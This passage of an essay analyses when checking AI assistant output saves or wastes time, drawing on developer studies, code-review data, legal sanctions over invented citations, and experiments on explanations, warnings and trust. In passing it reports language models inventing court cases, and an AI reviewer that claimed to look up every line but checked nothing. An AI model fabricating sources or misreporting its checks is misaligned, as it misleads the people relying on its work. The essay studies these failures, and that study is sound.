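The best-known evidence that AI assistance can take more time than it saves is a study by the evaluation group METR. In early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed. Lijo reanalysed the data and found that total hours rose by 24%. Developers also spent 14.9 minutes per task on fixes after review when they had used AI and 9.7 when they hadn't, although that difference could be chance.

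This slowdown no longer describes even the tools of a year ago. In METR's follow-up from late 2025, developers who returned from the first study were 18% or 25% faster with AI, depending on the method. The size of the gain is uncertain, because only nine developers returned and METR warned that selection may have distorted the results. Still, developers who gave up AI assistance because of the first study have reason to try it again.

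The first study still gives reason to distrust impressions, because its developers misjudged by about 40 percentage points how much AI had changed their speed. An analyst who says checking has used up all the time the assistant saves, or hardly any of it, could be just as wrong. The student's estimate that sifting through fabricated sources would take longer than finding real ones was also an impression rather than a measurement.

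### Review at work

Good measurements of how long people spend checking AI output at work are hard to find. Software companies have the most data, because their systems record when a programmer submits a change, when a colleague reviews it and when it becomes part of the product. But these records measure how long a change waited, and a change that waited three days may have taken only ten minutes to review.

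*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed one company as its programmers started using AI. After adjusting for size, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance than other changes by the same programmer in the same month. Meanwhile, the share of all changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

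The company partly solved its shortage of reviewers by having people review less. The researchers found no sudden drop in quality afterwards, based on signs such as how often programmers later had to undo or fix a change. The AI reviewers may have caught what people would have caught, or people may not have been finding much in the kinds of reviews they now skipped. Either explanation would mean some of the earlier human review was not worth the time, though gradual damage might take longer to appear.

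*What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites a much larger figure from Faros AI, which sells software analytics and examined records from 22,000 developers. Faros found that between each organisation's periods of lowest and highest AI use, the median time in review rose by 441.5% and changes accepted without any review rose by 31.3%. The direction agrees with the first study, but the size deserves little weight because other things will have changed between those periods and the company has a commercial interest in the problem.

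By contrast, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that in public projects on the website GitHub, changes written by AI agents were accepted faster than human ones in every month studied. They were also less likely to be reviewed, although that gap was shrinking. The comparisons did not control for the programmer or the size of the change, so the agents may have had easier jobs. The speed may also have come partly from the missing reviews, in which case it resembles the 6-minute brief.

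Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect such shortages throughout the economy. They argue that as AI makes work cheap to produce, people's capacity to verify it will become the main limit on growth, and that firms will have an incentive to deploy unverified work because others bear much of the risk. The software data show longer waits and less human review, which fits both claims. But the argument applies only to work that still needs checking, so a shortage of people to check work does no harm where the error rate has fallen below break-even.

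### Checking drafts that have no errors

In Lijo's experiment with company briefs, the small model that wrote the 140 error-free drafts had a larger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, review 20 of them. The reviewer, which had no information about the drafter's record, looked up every line of all 20 briefs and corrected nothing. Drafting and reviewing together cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having the larger model write the briefs alone. Neither method left any errors in the briefs.

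The comparison somewhat exaggerates the resources review requires, because the two-model method also had to produce a separate draft. But the review itself added nothing, and Lijo could justify dropping it. About 65 fully checked briefs with no errors are enough to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 4.7%, which is low enough that full reading is no longer worthwhile. The 140 drafts easily meet that standard, but not the stricter one for doing no checking at all.

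Better drafts reduce editing even if nobody decides to edit less, because they contain fewer errors to correct. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) studied volunteers who edited AI-written audio descriptions, which tell blind viewers what is happening in a video. The volunteers contributed 33% of the final text when the drafts came from a weaker system and 7% when they came from a better one. Those who changed more also tended to take longer, with a correlation of .71.

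Checking doesn't fall in the same way. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI-written reports on 24 patients and changed only about 8% of the content. They still reported no significant saving of time, because they were responsible for the reports and had to verify everything. Three physicians' impressions are weak evidence about minutes, but the reason they gave would apply however good the drafts became. Ahuja's tests include a more extreme case. Every model he tried extracted fixed fields from fund documents without a single error, and a tool that expresses no confidence in its answers would still leave a reviewer no basis for checking only some of them. (The documents were synthetic and tidier than real ones.)

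An old error can lead the analyst to waste time on checks long after its cause is gone. Suppose the analyst started reading every brief in full when the assistant erred in 5% of them. Each check took 28 minutes and prevented 30 minutes of damage on average, so checking was barely worthwhile. If a new version errs in 0.5% of briefs, each check still takes 28 minutes but prevents only 3 minutes of damage on average, so the analyst loses 25 minutes per brief. At one brief per working day, that is more than 100 hours a year.

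After a long run of clean drafts, this analyst can at least notice that the checks have stopped finding errors. Someone who went back to writing by hand sees no drafts, so they can't learn from their own work that the assistant has improved. The students who stopped using language models for some tasks in 2025 may still be avoiding problems that newer models no longer have.

Trying the assistant again takes little time. The analyst can ask for one brief and check it in full in 34 minutes, which are lost if the draft is useless but replace 90 minutes of work by hand if it is usable. On average, the first attempt saves time if the chance of a usable draft is above 38%. A lower chance is enough to make the trial worthwhile if the analyst would go on to use the assistant for later briefs.

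In Huang and colleagues' model, the same improvement in an AI that makes the careful analyst's checks unnecessary can lead workers who check poorly to stop checking too early. As the AI improves, more of these workers find it worthwhile to delegate without checking, and the quality of their work falls if the AI is still less accurate than they are.

### When a single escaped error is too many

Lawyers may always need to check an assistant's citations, even as its error rate falls. Language models sometimes invent court cases, and a lawyer who cites one may be fined, lose the client's appeal and have a judge describe the mistake in a public ruling. Suppose that confirming a case exists takes 3 minutes and that citing an invented one does as much harm as losing 100 hours of work. Checking is then worthwhile if more than one citation in 2,000 is invented. Checking a filing with 20 citations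 takes an hour.

A lawyer who already looks up every citation and finds an invented one has no reason to change anything, so the error adds no further checking time. A lawyer who was not looking them up should start, but should have been doing so anyway, so the hour that the lookups add to each filing should not be attributed to the error.

Some lawyers ignore even that reminder. In April 2026, according to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*, the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned an attorney who had learned that one of his citations was invented and promised not to repeat the mistake. He then cited more nonexistent cases "at the end of the very next sentence", as one justice put it. At least one other lawyer was sanctioned that week for continuing after a warning. The sanctions fell on the lawyers themselves, so they can't have skipped the checks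 because someone else would bear the consequences.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with AI errors. By spring 2026 it contained more than 1,400 decisions from the previous three years. The number added each quarter had grown rapidly, then levelled off at 350 to 400. The database includes cases where people represented themselves, and it covers only errors that a court noticed. It can't show what share of lawyers check their citations, or whether the levelling off came from better models, more careful lawyers or something else.

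A lawyer can quickly check whether a cited case exists because the answer is yes or no. Checking whether it supports the argument requires reading it, which can take as long as the research the assistant was supposed to replace. A lawyer who checks both may save very little time, but one who checks only that the cases exist could still cite a real case that doesn't support the argument.

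## What lowers the cost of checking after an error?

A tool that found the relevant paragraph of a cited case would help lawyers check faster whether the case supports their argument. In Lijo's formula, such a tool would lower k, the average time it takes to find an error. Other remedies change the user's estimate of the error rate, or which outputs the user checks, without changing k.

### Answers that are easy to verify

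With the same example values, halving k from 5 minutes to 2.5 lowers the total cost from 9.5 minutes per brief to 6.6 for an assistant that errs in 2% of briefs.

Faster checking can increase the total extra time spent checking after a caught error. With faster checks, an analyst who has seen one error in 100 briefs and then catches another should add 1.7 minutes to the next check instead of 3.5. But each minute of checking now prevents more damage, so checks are worth doing at lower error rates and the analyst should keep them up for longer. If all later briefs are clean, the extra checking adds up to about seven hours instead of four.

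*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an AI's explanations improve people's decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the answer. Suppose an AI says that a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person has to solve the maze to check the claim. If the AI highlights the path, the person only has to trace it. Tracing can only confirm the claim, because a highlighted path that runs through a wall doesn't rule out another path.

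Most explanations that researchers have tested instead list the facts that most influenced the AI's prediction, such as details about a defendant when the AI predicts another offence. A judge can find those details sensible or odd and still not know whether the prediction is right.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 tests of explanations from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In the five tests where it did, people with the AI did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, people with the AI did no better than whichever did best alone, the people or the AI. In the remaining three, people with the AI did better than either alone, but they also did so when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

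Fok and Weld made this split themselves, after the results were known. The studies also used different tasks, so the split may partly reflect which tasks have checkable answers. For example, no explanation could let a judge verify a prediction about the future. The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues are better evidence because they varied how much an explanation eased checking within a single task.

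For the analyst, a link from each figure to its line in the filing is equivalent to the highlighted path. A paragraph on how the assistant chose the figures would be more like the list of influential facts.

### Passages or explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared these two kinds of help. They gave 162 people answers that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. The researchers had asked the AI for plausible errors, so about 30% of the answers were wrong. Participants marked each answer right or wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and another saw a language model's explanation.

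| What people saw | Time per answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Trust in the AI's answers (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 s | 91% | 74% | 4.1 |
| Three passages | 33 s | 84% | 81% | 4.3 |
| Model's explanation | 25 s | 98% | 41% | 5.4 |

The two middle columns follow from the overall accuracy and acceptance rates in the paper, assuming that exactly 30% of answers were wrong.

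People who saw the passages took over a quarter less time with no measurable loss of accuracy, but they rejected more right answers. At work, that would mean spending time "fixing" correct figures. People who read the explanations saved even more time but missed most of the wrong answers. They also accepted nearly every right answer, which is the only reason their overall accuracy was not reliably lower.

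People checking with an explanation instead of the full article took 20 seconds less per answer but missed about one more error in every ten answers. If we ignore the correct answers they rejected, using the explanation is worthwhile only if a missed error wastes less than about three and a half minutes.

The experiment may understate how useful explanations can be. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it seemed correct, but they had prompted that AI to justify the answer, though it sometimes disagreed with it anyway. Participants who believed they were reading an independent check had good reason to rely on it. A model that looked for errors, or gave the arguments for and against the answer, might have misled them less.

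Passages also have limits when an answer draws on several parts of an article. On those answers, people with the full text were clearly more accurate than people with explanations and possibly more accurate than people with passages. A passage is probably enough to check a net income figure, but not a claim about why profits fell.

Other studies have found the same problem with explanations. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several in which explanations made people agree with an AI more often, whether or not it was right. The paper proposes scoring a model's justifications by how well they help people tell right answers from wrong ones, and finds that rewriting the justifications with outside information can raise the score without retraining the model.

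Showing people alternative answers doesn't solve the problem either. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two most likely answers to questions on which its confidence was low. Their accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on questions the model got right, but by only 5 points on those it got wrong, which could be chance. Seeing two answers tells people that the model is unsure but gives them no evidence for choosing between the two.

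A source also has to exist before anyone can check it. In *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over screenshots of chatbot answers. Half saw source labels under each answer and a short reminder to verify it. This group said they were slightly more likely to check (4.7 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.4 for the others). They also opened a panel of source information more often (42% compared with 27%), though that difference was not significant after adjustment. But the labels were generic, such as "authoritative source A", and led to no real document, so they may have made people more willing to check but could not have made checking faster. It is hard to find good counts of how often chatbots' everyday answers include a source that opens.

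Fixing the error must also be easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help. They were less likely to correct its wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort.

### Checking where errors are likely

An assistant can also reduce checking time by marking doubtful outputs. Suppose it errs in 2% of briefs and marks 10% of briefs as uncertain, and 80% of the errors are in the marked briefs. The marked briefs then have an error rate of 16%, so it is worth spending almost 15 minutes checking each one. The unmarked briefs have an error rate of 0.44%, which is below the break-even rate, so they aren't worth checking. Average checking time falls from 4.3 minutes per brief to 1.5, and the share of briefs that go out wrong falls from 0.85% to just under 0.5%.

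A caught error in a marked brief would then give the analyst little reason to check the unmarked ones. An error in an unmarked brief would be much more worrying, because it might mean the marks had stopped working. To find such an error, the analyst would need to spot-check unmarked briefs occasionally.

This works only if the assistant's stated confidence tracks its accuracy. UC Irvine (2025) reports that people generally overestimate how accurate language models are, and that wording that conveys uncertainty helps them judge better. Li and Steyvers' participants learned to use even an overconfident AI's stated confidence, but they were told the right answer after every round.

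Someone who has tested the assistant could instead tell users where it fails. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, had people spot fake hotel reviews and classify satellite images and birds. Each person judged 30 items. A simulated AI was right on 95% of 20 ordinary items, but on only 40% of one group of five and 20% of another. Some participants saw a note on the items in those two groups, such as one saying that the model confused two classes 80% of the time.

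The notes clearly helped with one group, two similar species of woodpecker. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these than people without AI, but those who also saw the notes did about as well as people without AI. When people judged whether reviews were fake, the notes didn't help with the reviews they described. Because a review is either real or fake, participants could have been right 80% of the time in the AI's worst group by reversing its verdicts, but they evidently didn't.

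Overall, people who had the AI and the notes were more accurate than people without AI on the review and bird tasks, but not significantly more accurate than people with the AI alone. With about 25 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of how people respond to false AI answers, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) say the notes improved error checking in all three tasks, which is more than the results support.

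Useful notes also require the assistant to have weaknesses that someone can describe. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) judge a possible weakness by its share of all the model's errors and by its ratio of wrong answers to right ones. They tested two models that are now old on school maths problems, looking for skills with a ratio of at least 0.5, meaning at least one wrong answer in three. GPT-3.5 had five such skills, which accounted for 38% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had only one, which accounted for 11%, so a user who learned to avoid it would still have met the other 89%.

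Better models may therefore have fewer glaring weaknesses to warn people about. But the analyst should check any kind of brief that is wrong more than once in 118, which is a far lower threshold than an error ratio of 0.5. Much milder weaknesses would therefore be worth knowing about, although finding them would take more testing. The automated methods that Stringham and colleagues tried had mixed success even at finding the glaring ones.

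Their user study found that teaching people a model's weaknesses helped them predict when it would fail. An earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues found no improvement in people's answers after similar teaching with a language model. Both results can be true, because someone who knows the AI is probably wrong may still not know the right answer. Analysts with the filings can look up the answer, so better predictions of the AI's failures should help them more than they help someone taking a quiz.

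### Warnings

Warnings are easier to provide than notes on specific weaknesses, but they work less well. Scientific American describes an experiment in which researchers at Boston University warned students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and performs poorly on complex maths. Students warned about summaries were significantly more likely to verify them, but the warning about maths had no significant effect, and few students verified the maths answers.

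Some students said they already trusted AI to do math when they arrived, and some said the time limit had kept them from checking. Chi B. Vu, one of the researchers, said the message was "overridden by competing pressures and trust in certain tasks" rather than simply ignored.

Both reasons fit the formula. Time is scarcer under a deadline, so checking has to be more useful to justify each minute. And a student who has seen ChatGPT get a lot of maths right has a long record to weigh against a one-sentence warning. That student may even have been right not to check, since AI has improved so much at maths that such a warning can quickly go out of date.

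General warnings seem to do even less. Blanchard and colleagues found that warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the remedies they reviewed. In one of the reviewed studies, by Kıyak and colleagues, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Only six of the 18 reviewed studies examined whether people checked anything, so a warning could have changed checking in some of the others without anyone measuring it.

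Correcting a specific falsehood works better than lowering readers' trust in a text, which doesn't show them which sentence is wrong. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) warned some readers about AI-generated information before they read a misleading article. The warning lowered their trust in such information, but the article influenced their reasoning as much as that of readers who weren't warned. A short disclaimer had no effect either. Correcting the falsehood afterwards did reduce the article's influence.

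Lijo's AI reviewer had a similar problem. It noted that its error rate was unverified but then checked nothing. The spacecraft students learned more from experiencing failures than from being told that failures could happen. But in experiments at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, which Scientific American also described, feedback on each item and cash for correct answers made people follow a faulty AI less often, though some still followed it.

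### Adding a second checker

The analyst could have another person or AI check the drafts first. If that checker visibly corrects a wrong figure, the analyst learns that the assistant made an error and that the checker caught it.

*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) examined how people respond when a human's error is visibly corrected. In a simulation, 157 people played students choosing courses with a human adviser's help. In half of the versions, the adviser at first missed that a course was not allowed, then found the problem in a rule book, found it by consulting an AI, or was alerted by an AI that monitored the conversation automatically. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule, and none could check it independently.

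People trusted the adviser less after an error, even though the error had done no lasting harm. Their trust in the AI did not measurably rise when it caught the error. The table shows how willing they were to use the adviser again, on a seven-point scale.

| Who checked | No error | Corrected error | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser alone | 6.4 | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| AI, when the adviser asked | 6.1 | 4.9 | 1.2 |
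| AI, automatically | 5.9 | 5.3 | 0.6 |

The drops suggest that an automatic safeguard softens the reaction to an error, but the differences between them could be due to chance. The AI was also always right and never showed its reasoning, so participants had little reason to change their opinion of it.

The roles are reversed when an AI assistant makes the error, and people may react differently. But if they react the same way, a visible correction will make the analyst trust the assistant less without making them trust the checker more. The analyst could then repeat checks the checker has already done.

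The analyst should care about how many errors get past both the assistant and the second AI that checks its work. When the analyst who has seen one error in 100 briefs watches the second AI correct another, their estimate of the assistant's error rate rises to about 2%. If the second AI catches two thirds of errors, only 0.66% of briefs reach the analyst with an error, and the analyst doesn't need to check them further. Without the second AI, the next brief would be worth 4.2 minutes of checking. The analyst can rely on the second AI this way only if they know roughly how many errors it misses, and two models may well miss the same ones.

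A human checker can save time for many readers at once. In *Verified, not generated* (2026), students used AI-written study materials that a named teaching assistant had verified. Several described relief at no longer having to judge the material themselves. One student, Matteo, did not trust AI but said of the teaching assistant, "If she says it's okay, then I'm okay". Another became more critical because of the verification. These individual accounts can't establish how many errors students missed because the material was labeled as verified.

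Relying on a second AI to check may also weaken the user's ability to check without it. MIT's *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes a four-week study of 67 people. Participants who relied on AI to verify facts got worse at spotting misinformation without it. If the same happens to the analyst, finding an error will take longer whenever the second AI is unavailable.

### Regaining trust and regaining accuracy

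After an error, an assistant can apologise, explain what went wrong or show that it has improved. These responses give the analyst very different amounts of information.

An apology alone gives no reason to lower the estimated error rate, unless reliable assistants apologise more often than unreliable ones. An explanation can be useful if it identifies a cause, such as a company's late filing, because the analyst then knows to check other late filers. But the explanation may be false, so the analyst should test it before cutting back on other checks.

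Showing that one recurring error is gone takes far less work than showing that the assistant is reliable overall. Suppose the assistant used to take the wrong quarter in half of its briefs on late filers. If nothing had changed, there would be only a 3% chance of five correct figures in a row. Checking five figures takes the analyst 15 minutes at three minutes per look-up, compared with the 164 hours needed to show that checking is no longer worthwhile for any kind of error. If all five are correct, the analyst can justify dropping the extra checks on late filers, but has little evidence about other mistakes.

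Kim and colleagues cite work by Han and Ko (2025) in which an obvious error sharply reduced trust and later corrections restored part of it. They also cite Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), who found that feedback about a system's limitations and errors helped people avoid both relying on it too much and abandoning it. Only the second result concerns whether people used the system appropriately.

Some messages aim to protect trust regardless of accuracy. *Immunizing with information* used messages meant to prepare people for a chatbot's failures. They described the chatbot as imperfect but "not inferior" and gave a figure for how much it understood. Some participants read 60% and others 98%, but they all saw the same dialogues, so at most one figure could have been accurate.

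Repairing trust after an error may restore over-trust, depending on the true error rate. Suppose an analyst estimates an error rate of 2% after a caught error, then reads a reassuring message and lowers the estimate to 1%. They now check each brief for 0.8 minutes instead of 4.3. If the true rate is 0.5%, the message saves them 2.2 minutes per brief overall. If it is 2%, they lose 1.5 minutes per brief overall, and the share of briefs that go out wrong doubles to 1.7%. The analyst can't tell from the message which rate is the true one.

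Higher trust is therefore a poor measure of whether a repair has worked. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, the explanations produced the highest trust in the AI's answers and the worst detection of errors. Cabrera and colleagues' notes did not measurably change how much people said they trusted the AI, but people who saw them followed it less often when it confused the woodpeckers.
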